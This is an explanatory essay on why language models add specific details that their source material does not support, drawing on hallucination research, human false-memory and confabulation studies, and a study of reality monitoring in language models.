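# Why language models add specific details that nobody supplied

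## What is an embellishment, and how does it differ from a factual error?

A large language model produces text in response to other text. People use these models to summarise articles, answer questions about documents, turn database records into prose and rewrite drafts. In all these tasks, the output sometimes contains a specific detail, such as a name, number, age or event, that the user neither supplied nor asked for. Researchers usually classify such additions as *hallucination*, a broad term for output that is false or unfaithful to its source. The term covers several different failures, and in this one the added detail may well be true.

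An *embellishment* is a specific detail, presented as fact, that the supplied material neither states nor implies and that nobody asked the model to invent. *Supplied material* means everything the model received for the task: the user's message, documents, earlier turns and tool results. A *factual error* is a claim about the world that is false. A detail can be an embellishment, a factual error, or both.

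### How a model writes

Models read and write in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and the computation starts again on the slightly longer sequence until the procedure picks a special end marker. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, a paper on catching hallucinations while a model is still writing, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole sequence:

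$$p(x_1,\dots,x_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, including the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

The probabilities depend on the sequence, which contains the supplied material, and on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hallucination research, describes the usual stages of training. Pre-training fits the weights to trillions of tokens, collected mostly from the web. Developers then tune the model on example responses and on human judgements of which responses are better. *Trained-in knowledge* is what the model can produce from the resulting weights without finding it in the supplied material.

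Suppose a model is summarising an article about the blues musician B.B. King and has so far written "King, a". The word "Grammy" in the article makes a phrase about awards more likely. The model's weights, shaped by training on many web pages about King, make particular numbers more likely. Both influences are combined into a single probability for each possible next token, and neither the probabilities nor the token the sampler picks includes any record of where it came from. That token then becomes part of the sequence, and the model uses it to compute the next one just as it uses the words of the article.

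A model can write "according to the article", but it generates those words the same way as the rest of the text, so the phrase doesn't guarantee that a detail came from the article. Some trace of the detail's origin may survive in the model's internal computations. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a detector that looks for such a trace, but a reader who has only the text can't check for one.

### Three summaries and a restaurant

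To get labelled examples for training that detector, Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran three additional models on tasks from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model responses to supplied texts with the hallucinated passages marked. A *judge model*, a language model that labels another model's claims as supported or unsupported, marked the new responses. The researchers then checked 90 of these responses by hand, containing 220 marked passages in total, and printed several. The three models are small and date from 2024, so the examples illustrate what an embellishment is but don't indicate how often a current model produces one.

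Qwen2.5-3B summarized an article about a ramp agent, an airport worker who loads baggage, who fell asleep in the hold of an Alaska Airlines plane that then took off. The summary added that the agent "had been working overtime", that he "was reportedly exhausted", and that the airline was investigating the cause. Bar-Shalom and colleagues count all three details as inventions. The first two are, since neither CNN's news story about the incident, *Emergency landing*, nor the statement Alaska Airlines published at the time mentions overtime or exhaustion. Both give his shift as 5 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. But CNN did report that the airline was investigating, so the article supports the third detail unless the dataset's copy lacks that line.

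A reader will take the word "reportedly" to mean that somebody reported the exhaustion. As far as the published accounts show, nobody did, and the model generated this source label along with the claim.

In another article, *Bluesman B.B. King ‘in home hospice care,’ his website says*, Ellis (2015) wrote that King "has 30 Grammy nominations". A summary by Mistral-Nemo called him "a 15-time Grammy winner". Bar-Shalom and colleagues classify this as a numerical contradiction, but the article counts nominations and the summary counts wins. Both figures are correct according to the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys and lists 15 wins and 30 nominations on its artist page, *B.B. King*. Ellis mentions King's first win but gives no total, so the number 15 is not in the article. It most likely came from the model's weights.

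Another response added a correct explanation of DNA replication that was not in its source passage, and the judge model flagged the explanation as baseless. This is the same kind of case as the 15 wins, but the added text is longer.

Only the restaurant descriptions contain a clear contradiction. Qwen2.5-7B received a structured record for a restaurant called Finch & Fork with the outdoor seating field set to "False", but it wrote that the restaurant had outdoor seating.

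### The grid

We can sort these cases by whether the supplied material supports the detail and whether the detail is true. Support needs three rows because the material can support a detail, contradict it, or leave it open.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The material states or implies it | "30 Grammy nominations" | "first Grammy in 1970" |
| The material leaves it open | "15-time Grammy winner"; the DNA explanation | *"12-time Grammy winner"* |
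| The material rules it out | *"first Grammy in 1971"* | "outdoor seating" at Finch & Fork |

The entries in italics fill cells that would otherwise be empty, and no model wrote them. The top right cell comes from a small error in the King story. Ellis dates King's first Grammy to 1970, while the Academy lists it under 1971. A summary that repeated 1970 would be faithful to its source but, according to the Academy, wrong.

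Embellishments occupy both columns of the middle row. The overtime claim belongs in that row, but nobody can say in which column. The man may well have been exhausted, since he did fall asleep at work. Finding out whether the claim is true would take an interview with him or a look at his time sheet, but anyone with the article can check in two minutes that the claim is not there. This is a good reason to define an embellishment by whether the source supports it, regardless of whether it is true. Bar-Shalom and colleagues make much the same point about their data. Every response comes with a supplied text, so a hallucination there is an unsupported claim rather than a factual error, and one can check the label against the text.

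The source supports neither a contradiction nor an embellishment, but it is better to keep the two apart. The material answered the question about outdoor seating and the model gave a different answer, whereas the material contained no answer about the overtime. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports how much of the marked text in *RAGTruth* is "baseless" (the middle row) and how much is "conflict" (the bottom row). In answers to questions, 28,986 characters are baseless and 2,349 conflict with the source. In summaries, the figures are 11,840 and 6,151. The paper's detector found 76% of the evident baseless text and 83% of the subtle baseless text, but only 16% of the evident conflicts and 18% of the subtle ones. The suggested explanation is that baseless content often has no counterpart in the input, so its internal representation stands out, while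 a conflict presumably resembles the passage it misstates.

This result means that a single "hallucination detection" score can look respectable while the detector misses most contradictions. It doesn't prove that the two faults have different causes, because it comes from one detector that works by matching output against input, and such a detector was likely to do worse where there is something to match.

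### Did anyone ask for it?

Some unsupported details are what the user wanted, so the grid also needs to include whether the user invited anything from outside the material.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was. The model answers Queen Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona. Although the user supplied no document to support the answer, this is an ordinary factual error, because the question called for knowledge from training and the model answered it incorrectly.

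In a second, more relevant example, they gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The paragraphs do not name a temple, but the model answered "Eihei-ji". The question called for a name from the paragraphs, and the model could have replied "the text does not say". This is *gap-filling*, making a claim about a point that the supplied material does not cover, whether or not the claim is correct. If a form or an instruction leaves no room for "the text does not say", a detail that the model invents to comply is a *forced fabrication*.

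### Hard cases

Fiction is the easy case because a user who asks for a short story is asking for invention. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures hallucination across nine kinds of task, excludes creative tasks. A request for expressive writing doesn't always permit invented facts, though. Someone who supplies the main dates of a grandmother's life and asks for a moving eulogy has invited warm prose, but hasn't given the model permission to add a war medal.

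Common-sense inferences are harder to classify, because material implies more than it states and readers expect a summary to include obvious conclusions. In one of the restaurant records the city is Santa Barbara. Qwen2.5-7B wrote "Santa Barbara, CA", the judge model flagged the phrase as unsupported, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues overruled the judge. A workable test is whether a careful reader, with only the material and ordinary background knowledge, would have to accept the detail. "CA" passes. If the material says a man fell asleep at work, the inference that he was tired comes close to passing. The inference that he was working overtime fails, since people fall asleep on normal shifts as well, and "reportedly exhausted" fails because it adds a claim that someone reported his exhaustion.

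The weak point in this test is the word "ordinary". A historian of the blues might regard King's 15 wins as ordinary background, and a model's weights hold the background knowledge of many specialists. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem with statements that nobody can verify. They note that many people would not call such a statement a hallucination if it agrees with common sense. Zhang and colleagues still classify it as one, to keep their standard clear, but concede that the matter is complex.

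A sensible default is an embellishment if the model presents it as fact. Suppose a user asks for an invitation to a meeting on Tuesday and gives no time. The model can add "I look forward to seeing you" without risking an error, but "10 a.m." is a specific claim about an arrangement that nobody made, and if nobody notices it, people will turn up at ten. "10 a.m. (please check)" would not be an embellishment, because it openly proposes a time instead of presenting it as fact. A file name that the model picks for a piece of code is also harmless, because the model is choosing the name rather than reporting a choice already made.

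The last hard case is a possibility restated as a fact. In the King story, his daughter told a local station that tests showed he "may have had a minor heart attack". A summary that said "King had a minor heart attack" would drop the "may" without adding a name, number or event. *RAGTruth* has a category for this, subtle conflict, which covers replacing terms with others that carry different implications or severity. It seems best to leave such cases there and reserve embellishment for added details. The distinction is a fine one, since the article does not support the stronger sentence either, and that sentence would mislead a reader just as badly. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* counts only 339 characters of text marked as subtle conflict in summaries and none in answers to questions. Either the error is rare or annotators tend to miss it.

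### Where embellishment falls in the established categories

Researchers have been classifying hallucinations for years and still disagree on how to do it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. The others used it for various mixtures of falsehood, unfaithfulness, bad reasoning and uncertainty.

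The oldest widely used division, according to Kim and colleagues, separates *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which add information that can't be verified from the source. It dates from when researchers mostly studied summarisation and translation, where there was always a source. Under this division, King's 15 wins are extrinsic and the outdoor seating is intrinsic.

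People then began routinely asking general-purpose chatbots questions without attaching a document, which made it unclear what the "source" was. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines them. Intrinsic now means inconsistent with the input, which includes content that the input merely fails to support. Extrinsic means inconsistent with the training data. The 15 wins therefore change from extrinsic to intrinsic, because they are not in the input but presumably agree with the training data. The overtime claim is also intrinsic because it is not in the input, but it fits another description in the paper, which says the input can neither support nor refute an extrinsic hallucination.

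In tasks with a supplied text, *HALOGEN* counts any fact that the text does not entail as a hallucination, even a correct one, and has no separate class for additions. Ravichander and colleagues then sort errors by what the pre-training data contained. In Type A, the data contained the correct fact and the model still got it wrong. In Type B, the data contained the incorrect fact, or the model took a fact out of context. In Type C, the data contained neither version. The overtime claim looks like Type C, though nobody seems to have searched for it. The 15 wins don't fit any type well, because the three types mostly describe ways of getting a fact wrong, though one could stretch "out of context" in Type B to cover them.

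| Scheme | Compares output with | "15-time Grammy winner" | "Outdoor seating" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intrinsic/extrinsic split | the source text | extrinsic | intrinsic |
| *RAGTruth* | the supplied passages | baseless information | conflict |
| Zhang and colleagues | the input, earlier output, world knowledge | input-conflicting | input-conflicting |
| Bang and colleagues | the input or the training data | intrinsic | intrinsic |
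| Ravichander and colleagues | the supplied text, where there is one | hallucination | hallucination |

The "input-conflicting" label in the third row is a little misleading. Zhang and colleagues define it as content that deviates from what the user provided, and they apply it to the Eihei-ji answer, even though that answer doesn't conflict with anything.

### Confabulation

Some writers would replace "hallucination" with *confabulation*, a clinical word for false memories that a patient produces with no intent to deceive. The change has not made AI papers clearer, because two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, define the word differently. Farquhar and colleagues, in a 2024 *Nature* paper on detecting hallucinations, used it only for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the sampler's random choices).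 Kim and colleagues restrict it to wrong answers that no change of wording or settings will correct.

To classify a model's wrong answer, Kim and colleagues ask the question again in 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and five sampling settings. If any of these variations gets the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, because they take the knowledge to have been in the model even though the first wording did not elicit it. If every answer is wrong and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The label depends on how many variations are tried, since further paraphrases can move a question out of the confabulation class but never back into it.

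The two definitions conflict in some cases and agree in others. Suppose a model is asked repeatedly for someone's date of birth. If it gives the right date half the time and various wrong dates otherwise, Farquhar and colleagues would call the errors confabulations, while Kim and colleagues would call them semantic illusions. If it gives the same wrong date every time, only Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation. If it gives a different wrong date each time, both groups would call the errors confabulations.

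Neither use applies to embellishment. Both examine wrong answers to a question that has a known right answer, but nobody asked how many Grammys King had won, and 15 is correct. Whether a model repeats a detail across attempts is also a poor guide to whether the source supports it. A model that has reliably learned King's record might add the 15 wins to every summary it writes, whatever the random seed, even though the article doesn't mention them.

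### Is this only extrinsic hallucination under a new name?

An embellishment is largely the same thing as an extrinsic hallucination, if "extrinsic" has its original sense. In that sense, an extrinsic hallucination is a detail that the source text neither confirms nor contradicts, which is true of every embellishment in a summary.

For Bang and colleagues, the typical extrinsic hallucination is a wrong answer to a question like who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, asked without a source document. If a developer announces that extrinsic hallucinations have fallen by half, a reader of the older literature will expect fewer invented details in summaries, while a reader of *HalluLens* will expect better answers to quiz questions. A model could easily improve at one of these without improving at the other.

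The older category of extrinsic content is also broader than embellishment, because it covers anything in an output that isn't in the source document, whatever the user wanted. A short story based on a newspaper clipping is full of extrinsic content, and there is nothing wrong with that. The definition of embellishment excludes the story because the user asked for invention, and it excludes guesses that the model marks as guesses because they aren't presented as fact.

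The main reason to have a separate term for embellishment is that the usual remedies don't fit it well. Bang and colleagues observe that giving a model extra knowledge makes it more factual, and that teaching it to decline when uncertain reduces hallucination without adding any knowledge. Neither would obviously have helped with the King summary. Mistral-Nemo produced the correct number of wins, so it didn't lack the knowledge, and a check for uncertainty might well have let the number through. The fault was that the model took the number from its weights and put it in a summary that readers would assume came from the article.

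## How do people come to report details they were never given?

People also add details when they recall something, and they usually believe what they have added. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described many cases in his 1932 book *Remembering*. Twenty people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, twice and wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later, then again after longer delays, sometimes of years. In their versions, canoes became boats and seal hunting became fishing. One reader, writing the tale out after six and a half years, wondered whether the characters' journey had been a pilgrimage and in the next sentence was sure it had, although the tale contains no pilgrimage.

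Bartlett mostly printed examples instead of counting errors, so the retellings give no error rate. Later experiments found the same pattern under tighter control. In the encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell describe an experiment in which people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher and often remembered hearing that he broke it. In another, people waited briefly in an office and later remembered books, which offices usually contain but this one did not. They also tended to forget things they had not expected to see there, such as a skull.

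In all these cases, people used general knowledge to make sense of what they saw or heard, and some of that knowledge ended up in their memories. Johnson, writing in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, recalls being bothered that this didn't explain why people's memories don't fill up with inventions if understanding always involves adding things. She and Carol Raye began studying how people tell real events from imagined ones.

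### Judging where a memory came from

In 1981, Johnson and Raye used the term *reality monitoring* for how people tell memories of real events from memories of things they imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out a broader framework for how people judge the origin of any memory, including whether an event was real or dreamed, and whether they heard something from a friend or read it in a newspaper.

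The framework's central claim is that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, because the memory has no label identifying where it came from. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists four kinds of evidence: sensory detail, such as colour or pitch; context, such as time and place; meaning and emotion; and traces of mental effort, such as reasoning. On average, memories of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail, while those of imagined events contain more traces of mental effort.

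Suppose someone can't remember whether they took a pill this morning or only thought about taking it. If they can recall the taste of the water and the view from the kitchen window, they will probably conclude that they took it. But they may be remembering those details from yesterday, in which case they could have reasoned sensibly from real memories and still be wrong. According to Johnson and Mitchell, accurate and inaccurate source monitoring judgments come from the same mechanisms. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so vividness doesn't guarantee that an event happened.

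Most of these judgments are quick and take no deliberate thought. People sometimes add a slower check, searching for more information and reasoning about it. In an example from Johnson and Mitchell, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to make this check when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when they are distracted or short of time, when they accept weak evidence, and when the possible sources resemble each other.

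According to the source monitoring framework, people need less information to recognise something as familiar than to say where it came from, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*. A person can therefore be right that they have come across a fact before but wrong about who told them.

The framework can fit almost any result after the fact because it includes so many kinds of evidence, with weights that can vary from one occasion to the next. Its best support comes from predictions that researchers made before they had the data. Garrison and colleagues tested one such prediction on 45 native English speakers aged 18 to 35. The participants saw or heard familiar word pairs. Some pairs were complete, like "Laurel and Hardy", and others lacked the second word, which the participants had to supply. They then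 said each pair aloud or silently. In the test, they were given the first word of a pair and had to decide whether they had perceived the second word, had imagined it, or had not met the pair before.

Saying a word silently is more like hearing it than reading it, so the researchers expected more confusion in the blocks with spoken words, and they found it. Participants also judged the source more accurately after speaking the pair aloud, which the researchers had treated as an open question.

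Participants recognised the pairs they had completed themselves better than the pairs they had received whole (89.8% against 82.8%, corrected for false alarms), so they remembered the imagined words well. But when they made mistakes, they were more likely to claim to have perceived an imagined word than to have imagined a perceived one. Remembering an idea well evidently doesn't stop people from mistaking it for something they saw or heard. The test came immediately after each block of 24 pairs, so the experiment can't show how much worse the confusion would get over days or weeks.

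### The word that was not on the list

The best-known laboratory method for producing false memories uses only lists of words. James Deese devised it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. The experimenter reads out words closely associated with "sleep", such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep" itself, which psychologists call the *critical lure*.

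Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, repeated the procedure with 24 undergraduates. Each student heard 14 lists of 15 words. On a later recognition test, the students marked as "old", meaning heard earlier, 81% of the absent lures, 88% of the related words that had been on the lists, and only 11% of the absent unrelated words.

The students also had to say whether they consciously remembered hearing each word or simply knew that they had. They claimed to remember hearing 44% of the absent lures. When they wrote down the words they could recall from a list without prompts, they included the absent lure 27% of the time. In a second experiment with 19 students, that figure was 42%.

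The source-monitoring explanation is that people think of "sleep" while listening, and later mistake the memory of the thought for a memory of the word. But the error rate depends heavily on the words used. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott's *Norms for word lists that create false memories* tested 36 lists and found large differences in how well they worked, even though researchers had built them all to produce this error. The method shows that healthy people make the mistake easily under conditions that encourage it, but it can't measure how much of an ordinary memory is false.

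### When witnesses have to answer

Maria Zaragoza and her colleagues studied what happens when people are asked to invent details, which word-list experiments don't ask them to do. In the first study, which Jennifer Ackil and Zaragoza published in 1998, children and college students watched a nine-minute film clip. An interviewer then asked them about things that clearly had not happened in the film. Some participants had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the others answered only when certain. In a later test, the participants said which details they had seen in the film and which they had only discussed in the interview. Some of those who had guessed remembered seeing what they had made up. Psychologists call this the *forced confabulation effect*, although these participants were healthy and knew at the time that they were guessing.

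In *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) combined 12 studies with 1,387 participants. They measured the effect as the difference in average false memories divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The average effect was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.00), which researchers would usually call medium-sized. But results varied so much between studies that the plausible range for a new study ran from −0.84 to 2.05, so a well-run replication could easily find no effect.

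The effect also varied with study design. It was 1.12 where each participant served as their own comparison, but 0.32 where researchers compared separate groups, with a confidence interval that included zero. Half of the 18 between-group results probably pull that average down, because they compare people who had to invent an answer with people who invented one voluntarily, and the voluntary inventors formed more false memories, by 0.36 standard deviations. When Riesthuis and colleagues looked only at comparisons between forced inventions and control items, the effect was 0.87.

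In experiments by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues, participants watched a video of a carjacking and then answered questions, some of them unanswerable, such as what logo was on a suspect's shirt when it had none. One group had to give an answer. The other group could say "I do not know", but some of its members named a logo anyway. When the same questions came up later, people who had volunteered an answer were more likely to repeat it than people who had been forced to give one.

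Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that freely produced answers later feel more like real memories because they contain more sensory and contextual detail. Selection could also explain at least part of the result. People who are free to decline will tend to answer only when a convincing logo comes to mind, whereas people under pressure also have to produce poor guesses, which they may find easier to reject later.

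Zaragoza and her colleagues found that when an interviewer answered a forced guess with "That's right" rather than a neutral "O.K.", participants had more false memories a week later and were more confident in them. False memories of larger inventions seem to take longer to appear. Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza showed people a scene in which a camp counsellor loses her balance and falls, told them that a prank had caused it, and made them describe the prank. After one week there was no robust sign of false memories, but after eight weeks participants misremembered the whole episode, possibly because they had forgotten the guessing sooner than the scene they had pictured.

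The questions may account for some of the effect, as Riesthuis and colleagues accept. Asking which logo was on a shirt implies that there was one, and decades of research have shown that misleading questions alter memory. An interviewer who asks such a question and refuses "I don't know" gives the witness a false premise and then requires them to add details to it.

### Confabulation after brain damage

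Confabulation in the clinical sense is a symptom of brain damage and some psychiatric disorders. In his 1995 book chapter *Confabulation*, Moscovitch calls it "honest lying", because patients don't know that what they say is false. He describes HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread damage to both frontal lobes after surgery for a brain haemorrhage. HW had been married to the same woman for over 30 years, but he told an interviewer that he had been married for about four months. He also said that he had four children, the eldest 32, and laughed: "Not bad for 4 months!" Asked how this was possible, he said that he and his wife had adopted them.

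Moscovitch calls the four-month marriage a *primary* confabulation and the adoption a *secondary* one, which HW produced to reconcile his first answer with having children. The popular idea that patients confabulate to cover embarrassing gaps might explain the adoption, but it can't explain why HW thought he was a newlywed.

In 1987, the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman drew a different distinction, now widely used, between *provoked* and *spontaneous* confabulation. Provoked confabulations are errors patients make when someone tests or questions their memory. Kopelman compared them to the mistakes healthy people make when a memory has faded, and suggested they may be a normal response to poor memory. Spontaneous confabulations arise without prompting and can be quite fantastical. Kopelman linked them to frontal-lobe damage on top of memory loss.

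Researchers disagree about what has gone wrong in these patients. One account is that they lose their sense of time and context, so memories from different decades get mixed up. HW's interview fits this account well. Moscovitch agrees that the confusion is prominent but regards it as a symptom rather than the cause, partly because patients also confabulate about things they never experienced. One patient, asked to describe a historical event related to the cue word "assassination", told a story in which Goliath died by accident during a shooting contest with David.

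Other accounts attribute confabulation to problems with retrieval (finding a memory) or monitoring (checking what was found). There is good evidence of retrieval problems. The most common error in confabulating patients is to give no answer at all, and most of them do very badly at unaided recall but normally on recognition tests, which supply the item so the patient doesn't have to search for it.

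A failed search, though, should produce silence or an answer with little detail. To tell a false story, the patient must also accept a wrong candidate and say it. Severe memory loss alone doesn't cause this. Many amnesic patients hardly confabulate, and one patient with a ruptured aneurysm stopped confabulating within two years although his memory remained very poor. Another patient recalled a normal amount of correct material but mixed in many inventions, and accepted many new items as old on recognition tests, as one would expect if the search still worked but the check on its results did not.

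Moscovitch concludes that poor searching causes the missing answers and poor checking causes the confabulations. This seems the most convincing explanation, but the evidence comes from very few patients. His own comparison using cue words included four confabulating patients, one of whom produced no responses, and he admits that his explanation of the patient with good recall came after the fact. The dispute is also partly about the definition of retrieval, since Moscovitch counts checking as a stage of it.

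### Poor discrimination or a low standard

A person whose checking fails may be unable to tell real memories from false ones, or may be able to tell them apart but accept too little evidence. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure these separately. Imagine a test containing some words that a person heard and some that they did not. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the proportion of heard words that the person accepts as heard. The *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the proportion of unheard words that they accept. *Discrimination*, or d′, measures how well the person separates the two kinds of word, and the *criterion*, *c*, measures how much evidence they demand before accepting one:

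$$d' = z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A criterion of zero favours neither answer, a positive one is strict, and a negative one is lax.

Take a person, Ana, with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16:

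$$d'=0.994-(-0.994)=1.99\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,0.994-0.994\,]=0$$

Ben has a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31:

$$d'=1.476-(-0.496)=1.97\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,1.476-0.496\,]=-0.49$$

Ben accepts nearly twice as many unheard words as Ana, but he distinguishes heard from unheard words just as well. He says "heard" on weaker evidence, so he also recognizes more of the words he did hear. A third person, Cleo, accepts the same number of unheard words as Ben, but for a different reason.

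| | *H* | *F* | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Cleo | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0 |

Cleo's standard is neutral, but her discrimination is poor. If Ben became stricter, he could cut his false alarms to 16% and still accept 84% of the words he had heard, whereas Cleo would accept only 50% of hers at the same false-alarm rate. Telling people to be more careful therefore works much better on Ben's problem than on Cleo's, and you can't tell which problem someone has from the false-alarm rate alone.

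Miller and Wolford applied this analysis to the word lists. They had to add lists that included the critical lure, because otherwise it would have no hit rate. They used versions of d′ and *c* that allow familiarity to vary more for one kind of word than for the other, so the figures don't follow exactly from the formulas above.

| Type of word | "Old" when on a list | "Old" when not on a list | Discrimination | Criterion |
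|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical lure | 97% | 81% | 1.37 | −1.19 |
| Related word | 88% | 36% | 1.63 | −0.35 |
| Unrelated word | 60% | 11% | 1.34 | 0.42 |

Students could tell studied words from new ones about equally well for all three types, but they set a much lower standard for accepting the lures. Miller and Wolford concluded that most of these "false memories" come from this lower standard. Students notice that a list was about sleeping, so when "sleep" appears on the test, they accept it on little evidence because it fits.

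Other memory researchers quickly objected. Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *False alarms about false memories*, replied that nothing in the data requires this interpretation, and Wixted and Stretch (2000), in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory*, argued that the results fit genuine false memory equally well. The reason lies in the arithmetic. Suppose that unheard words have an average familiarity of 0, heard words have an average of d′, and a person accepts anything above a cutoff λ. Then *c* equals λ − d′/2. If hearing "bed", "rest" and "tired" makes "sleep" more familiar by an amount *k*, whether or not "sleep" was on the list, both averages rise by *k*. Discrimination stays the same and the measured criterion becomes

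$$c=\lambda-k-\frac{d'}{2}$$

which is exactly what one would get if familiarity had not changed and the person had lowered the cutoff by *k*. The hit and false-alarm rates can't distinguish a person who accepts weak evidence from one whose evidence has become misleadingly strong.

Miller and Wolford knew of this alternative and offered a separate argument against it. Students wrote down absent lures 68% of the time before they had heard any list that contained its critical lure, but only 32% of the time afterwards. Their recall of ordinary related words barely changed. Perhaps actually hearing a lure taught them how strong such a memory should feel, and they raised their standard. This compares the first list with the next two, so it is suggestive at best. Gallo and colleagues, in *Monitoring false recognition with criterial recollection*, note that later experiments also went against a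 special criterion for lures, but they still regard criterion shifts as a serious concern for false-memory research in general.

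## Can a language model tell what it was given from what it made up?

The standard reality monitoring test uses only words, so psychologists can give it to a language model almost unchanged. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) did this with six open models in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They used pairs of related words from the same family of lists that lead people to falsely remember hearing "sleep". In half the trials, the prompt contained both words, and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, the second word was blank, and the model had to make one up. In every trial, the model also had to label the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

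Four of the models were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion or 27 billion parameters (weights). Each size came in a standard version and one that Google had trained to run on lower-precision numbers. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4, which is larger but uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The researchers varied how far back the model had to look. In the *single-turn* arrangement, it produced the word and judged its source in one reply. In the *trial-chain* arrangement, it did both over four turns. In the *episodic-chain* arrangement, it went through a block of pairs before the first source question.

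### Judging the source straight away

Without a delay, all six models correctly identified every word they had generated. They could have taken the answer from the prompt, which still showed whether the second word had been blank. A model that always answered "internal" would also score 100% on these words, and some leaned towards that answer. In the trial-chain arrangement, Gemma 3 12B identified only 48% of the supplied words as supplied and labelled about half as its own. Llama 3.3 identified 94% of the supplied words in the single-turn arrangement and all of them in the trial-chain arrangement.

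Many errors began earlier, when the model miscopied the word, which Ranjan and colleagues call a *reading hallucination*. If the prompt contains "pillow" and the model writes "blanket", "internal" is arguably the right answer about the word it wrote, but the experiment counts it as an error. Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63% of the supplied words when it had to do everything in one reply, and 10% when it worked over four turns.

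Across the six models, miscopying was the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgment. For correctly copied words, the estimated accuracy of source judgments was 91% for Gemma 3 12B and at least 95% for the other models the statistical analysis could estimate reliably. But miscopying can't explain every error. In the single-turn arrangement, Gemma 3 12B got the source right on all 53 trials where it copied the word correctly. In the trial-chain, its copying was much more accurate, but it got the source right on only 54% of the 129 trials where it copied the word correctly, which is close to chance.

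### After a delay

In the delayed test, a model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs. It then saw the first word of each pair again, without the second, and had to say whether the missing word had been supplied or was its own. People took much the same test in the "Laurel and Hardy" experiment. The researchers ran 4,800 of these conversations, which produced 72,000 source judgments. In half the conversations, the researchers also used each new prompt to tell the model whether its last answer was right.

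| | Supplied words recognised | Own words recognised | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 38% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Feedback | 57% | 57% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The last two columns are a rough calculation that applies the formulas for d′ and the criterion to the average accuracies. A hit is when a model correctly called its own word "internal". Without feedback, the models were poor at telling their own words from supplied ones, and they tended to call words supplied. Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each conversation, which is a better method because it doesn't blend good and bad models. They found that d′ was close to zero for most models. The exception was Llama 3.3, with a d′ of 2.01 in the shorter conversations, about the same as Ana's in the worked example, and 1.62 in the longer ones.

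Ranjan and colleagues see the higher accuracy for supplied words as support for the source monitoring framework, which holds that memories of real events carry more perceptual detail. The d′ figures make this doubtful. A model that calls nearly everything "external" will score well on supplied words whatever evidence it has. In an extreme case, the lower-precision version of Gemma 3 27B labelled all its own words as supplied in 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback. People also mistake their own words for supplied ones more often than the reverse, but they tell the two apart at well above chance.

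On average, feedback almost removed the lean towards "external" but didn't improve discrimination. Individual models changed in opposite directions. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. A randomly chosen correct judgment had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 34% of the time. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, which means that it tended to mistake its own words for supplied ones and vice versa. A model can be this consistently wrong only if it has some information about the right answer. Feedback also multiplied the odds of miscopying a word by 3.7, even though the correct word was in the prompt.

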